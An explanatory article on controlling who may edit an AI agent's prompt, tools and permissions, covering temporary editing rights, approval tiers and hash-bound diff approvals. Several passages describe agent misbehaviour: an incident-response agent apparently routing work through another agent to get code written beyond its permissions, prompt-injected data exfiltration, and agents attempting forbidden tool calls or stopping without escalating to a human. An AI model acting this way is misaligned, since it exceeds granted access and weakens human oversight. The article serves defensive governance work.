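# Just-in-time authorisation of changes to an AI agent's prompt and permissions

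## AI agents, their configuration and the people who can change it

Under just-in-time authorisation, nobody has a permanent right to edit an AI agent's prompt, tools or permissions. An employee requests authority when they need to make a change, receives it for that change or for a short period of editing, and loses it automatically afterwards. Many security teams already handle administrator accounts this way. Its use for agents is newer, and vendors describe most of the parts separately. No organisation appears to have published a full account of the arrangement in operation, and there seem to be no trials of its effect.

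An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes agents that retrieve information, call on other services and alter outside records on a user's behalf. Typically the user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information, so two ways of meeting the same request can involve different data. Most of the research in the survey concerns those operations, for instance whether an agent may send a given document to a given recipient. Authorising changes to an agent's prompt and permissions controls what people do, and it applies earlier, when somebody decides which instructions the agent will receive and what it will be able to access.

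### The parts of a configuration

An agent configuration is the set of stored settings that determine what instructions an AI agent receives and what it can access. These settings turn a general-purpose model into, for example, a refund agent or a coding agent. They cover the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request), the tools, the permissions, the connected accounts and the monitoring settings. *Define your agent*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a "reusable, versioned configuration" of model, system prompt, tools, connections to outside services and skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task). A developer creates the agent once, and each new session (one run of work or conversation) refers to it by an identifier. Every update that alters a setting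 produces a new version.

Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, places one shared Claude agent in the channels of Slack, a workplace messaging service, where anyone in the channel can give it work. The product is in public beta, so details may change. Administrators define the credentials that let Claude log in to other systems. They also define its repository access, connectors, skills and plugins, and standing instructions, as listed in Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*. A model setting and a memory for each channel also shape Claude's behaviour.

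According to Anthropic's documentation, people at several levels can change these settings. An Owner administers the company's whole Claude account. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can delegate much of the work to Claude Tag admins, and the set-up of particular channels to channel managers. Ordinary channel members also have some rights.

| Setting | What it determines | Who can change it for one channel |
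| :- | :- | :- |
| Repository access | Which stores of code Claude can read and write | Owners, Claude Tag admins, channel managers |
| Connectors | Which outside services Claude can reach, and with which credential | Owners, Claude Tag admins; channel managers within limits |
| Skills and plugins | How Claude uses a tool or follows a process | The same three; members can add plugins unless an administrator blocks it |
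| Standing instructions | Conventions that apply in every session | The same three; members too, unless blocked |
| Model | Which Claude model new sessions start on | The same three; members too, by asking Claude, unless blocked |
| Channel memory | Facts that Claude retains from the channel | Anyone in the channel, by telling Claude to remember |

Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* divides these layers into connections and plugins, which determine what Claude can do, and instructions and memory, which shape how it does it. The distinction is real but a little rough, since a plugin is itself a package of instructions. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns administrators that custom instructions are guidance and that they should not rely on them to block actions. A separate network layer, which Anthropic calls Agent Proxy, does the blocking. It sits between Claude's working environment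 and most outside systems, and it stops requests to any host that no setting allows. When a request matches an administrator's rule, Agent Proxy attaches the right credential, so the model never holds it. GitHub traffic passes through a separate proxy.

One setting, the "auto mode allow rule", belongs partly to both groups because it looks like a line of prompt but works much more like a permission. An administrator can write a plain sentence saying that a certain action, such as deploying to a test cluster from this channel, is normal and approved. According to Anthropic, Claude then takes that action without its permission checker stopping it and without anyone approving it at the time.

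Settings also pass down from one level to the next. When Anthropic introduced the access model, it described a baseline of connections and skills that administrators define for a workspace and that every channel inherits. The current documentation puts a further level on top, so that a channel receives whatever applies to all of Slack, then whatever its workspace adds, then its own additions. Administrators usually attach these in bundles, which are named sets of connectors, repositories, plugins and instructions for one kind of work. The rules for combining the levels differ by setting:

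- Repositories and plugins add up, so a channel has everything that any level gives it.
- Standing instructions run on from one another, with the Slack-wide text first and the channel's text last.
- If two levels hold a credential for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrower level and does not fall back on the other if it fails.
- A channel's model setting replaces its workspace's.

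For example, an engineering channel might have the company-wide instructions and document search, plus its own access to GitHub and the data warehouse. An Owner who edits the company-wide instructions changes the agent in that channel and nearly every other, even though the channel's own settings stay the same. Working out what the agent reads in one place means checking several sources, because bundles also contain instructions, as does the CLAUDE.md file in any repository that Claude copies into its workspace. Anyone who can edit that file can instruct the agent without opening a settings page.

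### Using an agent and changing it

Editing an agent's configuration changes the starting point of every later session, including those that other people begin, whereas the effect of asking the agent for a piece of work mostly ends with that work. In Claude Tag, a saved instruction applies immediately to every new thread in the channel, while threads already running keep the old text. Some other edits also affect existing threads. If an administrator changes the model setting, an existing thread normally switches at the next message, and a connector added halfway through a thread works there if somebody asks for it by name.

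The effect is larger for permissions because of a design choice in Claude Tag. Anthropic states that what Claude can do never depends on who asked. Claude acts in channels through its own accounts, so a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Adding a repository to a channel therefore opens it, in practice, to everyone there. Anyone can join a public channel, so Anthropic advises keeping powerful credentials in private ones.

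Ordinary actions can change an agent even when use and configuration have separate screens. A member who writes "remember for this channel: post reports as a table" in chat also alters later sessions. Renaming a channel can have a greater effect. If an Owner has attached a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, anyone who can rename a channel can give it the bundle's access by choosing a name that fits.

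By default, anyone in a Slack channel who also belongs to the company's Claude organisation can rewrite Claude Tag's instructions for that channel, using a link at the foot of Claude's replies. An administrator can block this for one channel, a workspace or all of Slack, but a channel manager can still edit the instructions of an assigned channel. When channel managers save changes on the editing page, the audit log records which fields changed but not their values, so an investigator could learn that the instructions had changed without learning what the new text was.

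These defaults are convenient for a team that wants an agent to follow the team's conventions, and for many channels the stakes are low. They are harder to defend when the agent can spend money or read customer records.

### Terms from access control

The terms for describing such rights come from computer security. An identity is the account under which a person or program acts. When somebody changes an agent, both the agent's identity and the editor's matter. Claude Tag, for example, opens code changes as the Claude GitHub App and queries a data warehouse under a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. The warehouse's log does not show who edited Claude Tag's instructions, so tracing a bad action back to a bad edit also requires a record of the edits and who made them.

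A permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets an agent or a person perform a stated operation on a stated resource. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology prefers the word privilege, and one definition in its *privilege* is a right that gives an entity access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. An agent has its own permissions, such as issuing refunds, and editors have permissions over the agent, such as writing its prompt. An employee who may edit the agent's permissions can give it a power the employee lacks and then ask it to use that power.

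NIST's *least privilege* defines the principle as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. People usually apply it to scope, for example by letting a copywriter edit a prompt's wording but not change the agent's tools. It applies just as well to time, since a copywriter who edits twice a month needs the right to do so for perhaps an hour of that month. Anthropic leans towards broader access for the agent itself, reporting from its internal use that Claude grows more valuable with each connected system and that the teams that benefit most give it generous access from the start. That advice barely addresses how many people should be able to change the agent's access afterwards.

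Standing access is a right that a person or program holds all the time, even when not using it. Just-in-time authorisation replaces it with authority that is granted when needed, for a stated purpose, and expires automatically. Microsoft defines the equivalent term, just-in-time access, as a model in which users receive temporary permissions for privileged tasks, so that an intruder or unauthorised user cannot use those permissions after they expire.

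An access broker is a service that receives requests for access, applies the organisation's policy, collects approvals, issues temporary authority and records the result. An approval is a recorded decision by an authorised person or policy to allow a request. A grant is the temporary authority that the broker issues after approval. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for agents' actions, where a grant delegates part of a user's authority under stated conditions and an approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The distinction also applies to editors. A manager's "yes" in a chat thread is an approval of sorts, but it gives the editor no access until a system issues a grant. If that grant has no end date, it becomes standing access.

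Separation of duties requires at least one person other than the proposer to approve a change. This rule is independent of whether editing rights are permanent or temporary. A company could require a second person to approve changes by people with permanent editing rights, or it could let people approve their own requests for one-hour access.

The term "just-in-time" can be confusing because it is also used for approving an agent's individual actions. Anthropic says it plans to add just-in-time credential grants to Claude Tag, which would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's scope. These grants would not determine who may rewrite the agent's instructions.

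### A permanent editing role and a right that expires

Cortex XSIAM, Palo Alto Networks' platform for security operations teams, uses conventional editing rights. It keeps reusable prompts in a shared library, and the company's *AI Prompts* describes three levels of access to it: None, View, and View/Edit. Under View/Edit, an administrator can tick "Manage prompts library", which lets the holder create, edit and delete prompts, and a separate box for prompts inside playbooks, the platform's automated workflows. In the company's example, a first-tier analyst uses the chat assistant but has no access to the prompts, more senior analysts can read them, and a security engineer has both boxes ticked. The company's *Agentic Assistant role-based access control* describes another View/Edit permission for the agents themselves.

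The documented role sensibly applies least privilege to scope by separating builders from users. This separation matters because teams can share one library prompt across playbooks or assign it to agents, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Use existing prompts*, so one edit may take effect in several places. (The company uses "system prompts" to mean its own built-in prompts, which are locked by default, rather than in the usual sense.) But the role has no end date, and individual edits don't require approval. An engineer who receives the role for a project in March can still rewrite a prompt in November, and so can anyone who has stolen the engineer's login.

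Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, a service for controlling administrator roles, can limit how long someone holds a role's powers without reducing those powers. An administrator can make a colleague "active" in a role, which gives the colleague its powers without any further step, or "eligible" for it. According to Microsoft, an eligible administrator's role stays inactive until needed, when the person completes an activation process and holds the role for a predetermined time. The process may include a request to designated approvers. For roles in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, an activation can last at most eight hours. Eligibility can be permanent, so a person can keep the right to request activation indefinitely.

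Microsoft built this for administrators of accounts and cloud services. Its documentation shows that expiring access is an ordinary feature that organisations can buy, but not that anyone manages agent prompts this way. An organisation could apply it to an agent by treating the right to edit the agent's configuration as a privileged role.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The shop, the agent and all the figures here are invented. The agent's system prompt has two sentences:

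> You handle refund requests from the shop's customers, using the order record and the refund policy. Approve refunds of up to £100 on orders less than 30 days old, and pass every other request to the support team.

Its starting permissions are short as well. The agent can:

- read the orders and payments of the customer in the conversation
- read the refund policy
- refund the original payment card, up to £100 an order
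- open a ticket in the support team's queue
- email that customer at the address on file

Six teams edit the agent, and 45 people between them hold standing write access.

| Team | People with write access | What they usually change |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Support | 14 | Tone, and when to hand over to staff |
| Payments | 8 | Refund limits and the payments connection |
| Marketing | 7 | Brand voice and seasonal offers |
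| Data | 6 | Logging and access to customer tables |
| Platform | 6 | Model version, tools and connected accounts |
| Legal | 4 | Wording on consumer rights |

The shop created a single "agent editor" role when three engineers looked after the agent. It added people as each team found a reason to adjust the agent, and the role grew to 45 people without anyone planning it. Because they all have the same permissions, a marketing writer who has only ever changed a greeting can also raise the refund limit or connect the agent to another database, at any hour and without telling the payments team.

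The £100 figure appears in the prompt as an instruction, which the model will normally follow, and in the payments permission as a limit, which the payments service enforces whatever the model does. If the marketing writer changed only the prompt to £500, the agent would promise refunds that the payments service refused. If a platform engineer raised only the permission, customers would probably notice nothing for weeks, until a £500 refund went through because the model misread a request or somebody got it to ignore its instructions.

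## Which changes need authorisation

A change to an AI agent needs authorisation if it could alter the instructions and information the agent receives, the systems and data it can reach, or what it can do without a person checking. The definition is based on effects because changes in many places can have the same effect. For instance, a rule that protected only Claude Tag's settings pages would not cover renaming a channel or editing a CLAUDE.md file.

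Amazon Web Services takes a similarly broad view in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommended practices for organisations that run agents. One practice, *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, counts system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries as behavioural configuration. It also recommends keeping a change history of escalation thresholds, which determine when an agent hands a matter to a person.

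The definition says "could alter" because an organisation has to decide whether a change needs authorisation before it knows what the change will do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) calls a change "authorization-relevant" if it could affect the grounds on which an agent holds its authority, and "authority-material" only if a fresh assessment finds that the authority itself has changed. Shajari is writing about an agent's authority to act, and tested the framework only with a simulated trading agent, but the distinction also works for edits, where the broader "authorization-relevant" test has to apply at the point of editing.

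Nearly every edit then needs authorisation, even correcting a comma. This is workable only because a policy can approve low-risk requests immediately, without a person, and still record who made each edit.

### Hard cases

People are most tempted to exempt small wording edits from authorisation. In April 2026 Anthropic added a short instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make replies less wordy. The instruction included the line "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it and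 promised to run a broad suite of tests for every later change to that prompt.

Even edits that don't change the meaning of a prompt can move test scores a little. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) changed only the whitespace in part of the instructions for two small language models. One model's score moved by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, and the other's by between −1.7 and +4.2. These models are far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest running a test several times before blaming a small drop on a particular sentence.

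New tools and wider credentials are easier to classify because both extend what the agent can reach, but a wider credential is easy to overlook. Suppose somebody in payments lets the refund agent's account read every customer's payments instead of only those of the customer in the conversation. This edit happens in the payments system and leaves the agent's prompt and list of tools unchanged, so the rule has to cover the payments system too.

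How dangerous an extension is depends on what the agent can already do. AWS's *Agentic security* warns about agents that combine access to sensitive data, external communication and exposure to untrusted content. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that make such an agent send the data out. The refund agent already reads payment records and messages from strangers, but it can email only the customer's address on file. If that restriction were removed, an attacker could have the agent send the data to another address.

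Lowering a number in the monitoring settings can either increase or reduce supervision. Suppose the shop alerts its payments team when the agent refunds more than £2,000 in a day, and staff also check 10% of refunds afterwards. Lowering the alert threshold to £1,000 increases supervision, while lowering the share of refunds checked to 1% reduces it. Both edits need authorisation, but cutting the checks deserves much closer scrutiny because the agent could repeat a mistake for longer before anyone noticed.

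An edit to a shared baseline can suit one agent and harm another. If the shop adds "Resolve the customer's problem in one conversation" to the instructions that all its agents inherit, the line might suit an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but it conflicts with the refund agent's instruction to pass requests that aren't about refunds to the support team. The broker has to compare each affected agent's combined configuration before and after the edit, and somebody responsible for the refund agent needs to take part in the decision.

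A new memory entry also counts as a change. An entry such as "for delayed parcels, count the 30 days from delivery" would change which refunds the agent pays, just as an edited prompt would. AWS's *Appendix A*, the index to the Agentic AI Lens, rates the risk of not validating what enters an agent's memory as high. But sending every remembered preference to an approver would make memory useless. A reasonable compromise is to authorise the kinds of facts the agent may store, including any it stores without being asked, and to treat an entry that works as an instruction as a prompt change.

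### Prompt changes and permission changes

Permission changes and prompt changes need different checks, because permissions determine what an agent can do, while the prompt influences what it is likely to do within those limits. A reviewer can work out the effect of a permission change fairly exactly by comparing the permitted operations before and after. Comparing two versions of a prompt leaves the effect on behaviour uncertain, so the reviewer also needs test results. The two kinds of change may also need different reviewers, since an engineer can judge a database permission but may not know whether a sentence added to the prompt misstates a customer's legal rights.

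A tool's entry in the configuration contains both permissions, which determine whether a call succeeds, and a description, which the model reads as part of its prompt when choosing a tool. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applied 67 alterations to the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description reduced task success the most, while removing a tool or adding a fake one reduced it by only about five percentage points. The ranking is tentative because the model completed just 16 of the 25 underlying tasks before any alteration. Even so, an organisation that let anyone edit tool descriptions, as if they were only documentation, would leave part of the agent's instructions unprotected.

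### If a prompt is no security boundary, why guard it?

Many security specialists argue that organisations should not rely on prompts for protection at all. In the chapter mentioned above, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control", as Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports. They want companies to filter data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model, and to refuse every tool call that no policy allows. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains that prompts are unreliable protection because a language model's output is probabilistic and an attacker can override its instructions through prompt injection, which hides new instructions in material the model reads. A fixed rule outside the model gives the same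 answer even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes an AWS example in which Sales and Finance staff share one agent. A Sales employee can use it to retrieve contracts but not Finance's data, because the restriction operates outside the agent. That restriction should hold even if a colleague edits the agent's prompt badly.

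An organisation with weak permissions should fix those first, but prompt edits still need guarding afterwards, because outside limits rarely cover everything that the prompt asks for. The refund agent's 30-day condition, for example, exists only in the prompt, because the payments service has no rule about the age of an order. If somebody changed "30" to "300", the agent would start paying refunds on orders nearly ten months old, and the payments service would allow each one.

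The shop should probably move the 30-day condition into the payments service. Conditions based on numbers and dates are easy to move. It is much harder to write a permission that depends on whether a customer is distressed or a complaint needs a lawyer, so some important instructions will stay in the prompt.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how much wording alone can change what an agent attempts. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and employment, and sent requests for forbidden data, many of them written to manipulate the model. The tools stayed the same, and only the end of the system prompt changed. It had three sentences urging caution, three urging the model to use its tools freely, or neither. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 73% of runs with the cautious sentences, 31% with neither, and 16% with the encouraging ones. Claude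 Sonnet 4.5 varied less, from 95% to 74%.

Deleting those three cautious sentences would leave every permission intact but more than double how often GPT-5.2 attempted something forbidden. The requests were mostly attacks, so ordinary use would presumably produce far fewer attempts. Newer models may also respond differently. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use its tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, mainly because it then called fewer tools. A reviewer could hardly have predicted this from the text.

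Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a layer outside the model that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. Under the neutral prompt, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points across all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a modest reduction. Limits outside the model therefore reduce the damage a bad prompt can do, but such a prompt makes the organisation depend on them more often.

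A prompt's wording can also affect whether a person hears about a problem. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents given impossible tasks had the same seven actions available under each prompt, including escalating to a human and stopping. One model, Fable, normally escalated and then stopped, but it more often stopped without escalating when the prompt included a line telling agents to stop if the tests were logically flawed. A similar line in the refund agent's prompt could mean that fewer cases reach the support team, even though the agent's permissions stay the same.

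### A new model with the same prompt and permissions

An agent can also change when its prompt, tools and permissions all stay the same. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an example from Anthropic, where Jason Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. The company uses a Claude agent in its incident response, the work that begins when a security alert wakes an engineer at two in the morning. The agent had three tools:

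- read-only access to production logs, which contain no personal information
- access to Slack, to open a channel for the incident and run the process there
- the ability to draft a Google Doc for the review afterwards

The security team was comfortable with the risk. The agent read only internal material. It could create documents and post messages, but it could not edit or delete anything or change permissions, and every action appeared in the company's security monitoring system. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel.

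In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. Immediately afterwards, the agent did something new during an incident. It found the root cause in an error trace before the human responder arrived, which completed its assigned task, and then used Slack to ask another Anthropic agent, which had access to the code, for a fix. The coding agent wrote and submitted one, and a human reviewed the code before it went into production. Clinton's team later worked out the sequence from the logs.

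The incident-response agent still had no permission to write code, but it could post in Slack, where an agent that could write code was available. This route was presumably open under Opus 4 too, so the agent could always have brought about changes that its own permissions didn't allow it to make. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit access and actions rather than rely on the current model's limitations. Clinton adds that the existing controls worked, and estimates that the worst result of the new behaviour would have been a proposed code change containing a production log line. Anthropic now uses this kind of communication between agents regularly. This is a single account from the company that makes the model, so it is good evidence that a model change can matter, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

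A rule covering only prompts and permissions would not have required a request for the switch to Opus 4.5. It would also have missed two of the three changes that Anthropic blamed for the Claude Code complaints. One reduced the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks before it answers, and the other introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Such a rule can also miss changes to neighbouring agents. If somebody gives an agent in Slack access to code, every agent that can message it may gain a route to that code. And if a configuration names a vendor's "latest" model instead of a fixed version, the model can change without anyone in the organisation editing anything.

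Requiring approval for the switch would not, by itself, have revealed the new behaviour, because an approver would have seen only one version number replace another. The request would have given the team a chance to test the agent on staged incidents, but the test would have needed to include the coding agent to reveal the behaviour. In the end, human code review contained the change.

### Risk tiers

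If all these changes need authorisation, most of them have to be cheap to authorise. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (an SME is a subject-matter expert) sorts changes into three tiers:

- **Tier 1, low risk:** minor changes to prompt wording, adjustments to logging, and similar edits that cannot materially alter behaviour. These need only automated tests.
- **Tier 2, medium risk:** new tool integrations, changes to a prompt's structure, and adjustments to model parameters. These need tests and a colleague's review.
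- **Tier 3, high risk:** greater autonomy, new categories of tool, model changes, and changes to guardrails. These need tests and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

The tests run first, so approvers only review changes that pass. AWS warns against applying the same light process to a wording tweak and a new tool. It also warns against requiring a human signature for everything, which slows teams down and gives them a reason to bypass the process. Its other warnings are about checkpoints without stated pass criteria, untested rollback procedures, and validation that ends once a change goes live.

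The Lens is less consistent about small prompt edits. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* calls for peer review of prompts and warns against treating changes to them as too small to need it, whereas tier 1 lets minor wording changes skip human review. The two are compatible if "minor" refers to an edit's effect rather than its length. That reading relies heavily on tests to detect the effect, and Anthropic's tests missed the effect of its length limit for weeks.

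The table sorts eight changes to the invented refund agent in this way. Changes in the highest tier need two approvers. The person who proposes a change cannot approve it.

| Proposed change | Likely effect | Authorisation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Replace "every other request" with "all other requests" in the prompt | None expected | Automatic, after tests |
| Add response times to the agent's log | More information for staff | Automatic, after tests |
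| Add a seasonal offer to the prompt | Customers may hold the shop to it | One approver: legal |
| Add a read-only tool for tracking parcels | The agent sees delivery data | One approver: platform |
| Change "30 days" to "60 days" in the prompt | The agent decides cases that staff used to decide | Two approvers: payments and support |
| Raise the refund limit to £500 in the prompt and the payments permission | Each mistake can cost five times as much | Two approvers: payments and platform |
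| Let the agent email any address | Customer data could leave the shop | Two approvers: platform and legal |
| Move to a new model version | Behaviour could change anywhere | Two approvers: platform and support |

The edit from 30 to 60 days replaces a single character, but it belongs in the highest tier because it gives the agent more autonomy. A system that sorted prompt edits by length would approve it automatically.

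Someone has to assign each change to a tier, and the proposer has an interest in a low one. Software can recognise a new tool, credential or model version from the setting that changed, but edits to prompt text are harder to classify. A cautious default would send a prompt edit to a person whenever it touched a number, a condition or an instruction about handing over to staff. Small edits can also add up, so it helps to compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one a person reviewed.

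AWS also recommends a time limit for approvals, so that requests do not wait for days while an approver is away. When the limit passes, a low-risk change can go through automatically and a higher-risk one can move to a backup approver. Automatic approval could only be useful in tier 2, because tier 1 changes have no human approver to wait for. However, a proposer could then avoid review by submitting a tier 2 request while the approver was on holiday. Sending tier 2 requests to a backup approver as well would prevent this.

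## Temporary editing rights and approval of one exact change

Once an organisation knows which changes need authorisation, it has to decide what an approver agrees to. A manager can let a colleague edit the refund agent for the next hour, or can accept one edit that the colleague has already written. The agent can also pause while it is running and ask a person whether it may issue a certain refund. Vendors use similar names for all of these controls, so a company can easily buy one thinking it is another.

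| Control | What the approver accepts | What remains open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Temporary right to edit | This person may edit this agent until a stated time | What the person writes |
| Approval of one exact diff | This text or setting replaces that one | Whether the change works as the approver expects |
| Approval of an agent's action | The agent may make this one tool call | What the agent's instructions and permissions will be tomorrow |

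*Agent tool governance*, from the software project platform GitLab, describes a beta feature in which an administrator sets each of an agent's tools to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Under Always Ask, the agent stops before using the tool, and the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. If the user rejects the action, the agent may try another approach. Always Deny hides the tool from the agent. By default, tools that write or delete need approval, and tools that only read do not.

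The person looking at the card decides about one tool call, but the choice of mode is part of the agent's configuration. An Owner sets the modes for a whole group of projects, and a project's Maintainer can make them stricter but not looser. If an Owner switches a deletion tool from Always Ask to Always Allow, the cards for that tool disappear in every project that doesn't have a stricter rule. GitLab's instructions for this change end with a "Save changes" button and don't mention a second approver. A company could therefore require human approval for every deletion an agent attempts and still let one Owner remove that requirement alone.

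The phrase "AI change authorization" causes similar confusion. The vendor marketing page *How to Keep AI Access Just-in-Time AI Change Authorization Secure and Compliant*, from hoop.dev, uses it for privileged changes that an agent makes to other systems. The agent proposes a change, a person clicks yes or no, and the access lasts for seconds or minutes. Someone who wants to control edits to the agent itself could easily end up with this kind of product instead.

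### What an hour of editing allows

A temporary editing right limits who can edit an agent and when, but not what they write. Suppose a manager gives a marketing writer an hour of access to correct the refund agent's greeting. During that hour, the writer could also change "30 days" to "300 days". Limiting the access to the prompt and excluding the agent's permissions would help, but the writer could still change any wording in the prompt.

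The time limit helps most against a stolen login, which can't be used to make edits outside the hour. It does little to prevent honest mistakes, because people make them while they are editing. When the hour ends, the writer can no longer change anything, but the mistaken "300 days" stays in the prompt until somebody else notices it.

An approver can instead authorise the exact content of a change by approving a diff. They see the old greeting beside the new one and accept only that replacement. A service can then apply the approved text, so the writer needs no access to the live configuration.

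Temporary editing rights are still useful when nobody can write the diff in advance, for example when an engineer needs to try several wordings to find out why the agent misreads a certain kind of request. A sensible approach is to let the engineer edit a test copy freely for an hour, then require approval of the exact diff before the result goes live.

LaunchDarkly, a company that sells software for changing how applications behave without releasing new code, already offers approval of diffs for agents. Fosbrook (2025), in *Approvals updates for AI Configs*, announced that customers could require approval before changes to an AI configuration go live. The company now calls these AgentControl configs. A reviewer can read the proposed changes as a list or as structured text, and can approve them without applying them, according to LaunchDarkly. LaunchDarkly's *Configuring approvals for an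 environment* gives customers three choices for these requests:

- how many approvals a change needs, from one to five
- whether people may review their own requests
- whether a change can go ahead after a reviewer has declined it

A customer who lets people review their own requests and requires only one approval has a record of each change but no separation of duties. LaunchDarkly also doesn't require approval to create a new variation (an alternative version of a configuration) that the application isn't using yet. This is harmless if people need approval to start using the variation.

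LaunchDarkly's approval settings add a check to ordinary roles but do not make those roles temporary. Every preset project role except Viewer includes permission to apply an approved change. The documented approvals therefore control the content of a change, and a customer would have to combine them with something like Microsoft's expiring roles to remove standing access as well.

### Older rules on changing a system

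The distinction between who may change a system and what they may change is much older than AI agents. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's main catalogue of security controls, has a rule for each.

CM-3, Configuration Change Control, is the rule on content. Under it, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal with explicit attention to security and privacy, approves or rejects it, and keeps records of the decision and the change. One optional enhancement uses software to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received", in NIST's words, and to flag proposals that have waited too long for an answer. Another requires tests before a change is final.

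CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change, allows only qualified and authorised individuals to access a system in order to change it. NIST mentions change windows, which confine changes to specified times, as one way of restricting access. A change window is a precursor of the one-hour editing right, but it typically opens on a schedule for everybody who has access, whereas a just-in-time grant opens for one person who has given a reason. An enhancement to CM-5 limits the privilege of changing live systems and requires the organisation to review those privileges at an interval it chooses. Someone who no longer needs the privilege may therefore keep it until the next review.

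Another enhancement, CM-5(4), requires dual authorisation, also known as two-person control, for changes to whichever components the organisation selects. The older wording, which STIG Viewer reproduces, required two qualified individuals to "implement" each change, while the current wording requires them to "approve and implement" it. Under both versions, the two people should be able to tell whether a proposed change correctly implements an approved one. NIST's wording doesn't specify whether the proposer may be one of the two. The invented shop's highest tier requires two approvers besides the proposer, so it meets the stricter reading, under which the proposer doesn't count.

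These rules appear to be current. NIST's notes for the minor release of August 2025 list changes to other parts of the catalogue but none to CM-3 or CM-5.

NIST has not yet explained how to apply them to AI agents. It is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline, proposes including CM-3 and CM-5 in the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail. It also describes a separate volume on agents and a plan to finalise the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. In October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the agent use cases as proposed.

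Applying the existing rules to an agent's prompt requires only a small inference. The catalogue defines configuration settings as changeable parameters in hardware, software or firmware that affect a system's security, privacy or functionality, and a system prompt clearly affects functionality. The catalogue does not specify how to ensure that the approved change is the one that goes live.

### Binding an approval to one exact change

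A broker can guarantee this by tying the approval to two hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check that two files are identical. A hash doesn't show what changed or whether it matters, so people still have to read the diff.

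The rule for a bound approval works as follows:

1. The requester submits the complete proposed configuration. The broker computes one hash of the present configuration and another of the proposed one, and shows the approver the diff between them.
2. If the approver accepts, the broker records the requester, the approver, both hashes, an expiry time and a number that makes the record usable only once.
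3. When the requester commits the change, meaning that they ask for it to go live, the service that stores the configuration computes both hashes again.
4. The service writes the new configuration only if both hashes match the record, the requester is the person named in it, the approver still has authority to approve, the expiry time has not passed, and nobody has used the record before.
5. If any check fails, the service writes nothing, and the requester has to ask again.

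The hash of the proposed configuration stops anyone from swapping in different text after approval, while the hash of the current one keeps the service from applying the approved edit to a configuration the approver never saw.

The single-use number prevents someone from reapplying an approved change after it has been reversed. Suppose the shop changes "30 days" to "60 days" at ten o'clock and restores the old prompt at eleven. The live configuration then has the same hash as it had before ten. If the original approval were reusable and lasted until noon, the requester could bring back "60 days" without asking anyone.

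Steps 3 and 4 also have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, another edit could arrive after the service checks the hashes but before it writes the file.

*Authorization you build*, a lecture from a course at UT Austin, teaches nearly the same construction for actions that an agent takes. Its sample approval records the approver, a hash of the intended action, a single-use number, and issue and expiry times 15 minutes apart. The program checks the important facts again just before acting. If any of them has changed, it must prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval". In the lecture's exercise, a tool has approval to publish 120 students' grades, but one score changes before it publishes them.

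The hashes reveal changes only to the data they cover. If the configuration names a vendor's "latest" model, its hash stays the same when the vendor replaces the model. The same problem arises with instructions the agent inherits from a shared baseline, unless the broker hashes the combined configuration. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests hashing the system prompt, the model identifier, the list of tools and the state of the agent's memory, and tying the result to the agent's credentials. Any change to these would then cancel the credentials and force a new authorisation. This goes further than the rule above, because the agent would lose its access even if somebody changed its configuration without going through the broker.

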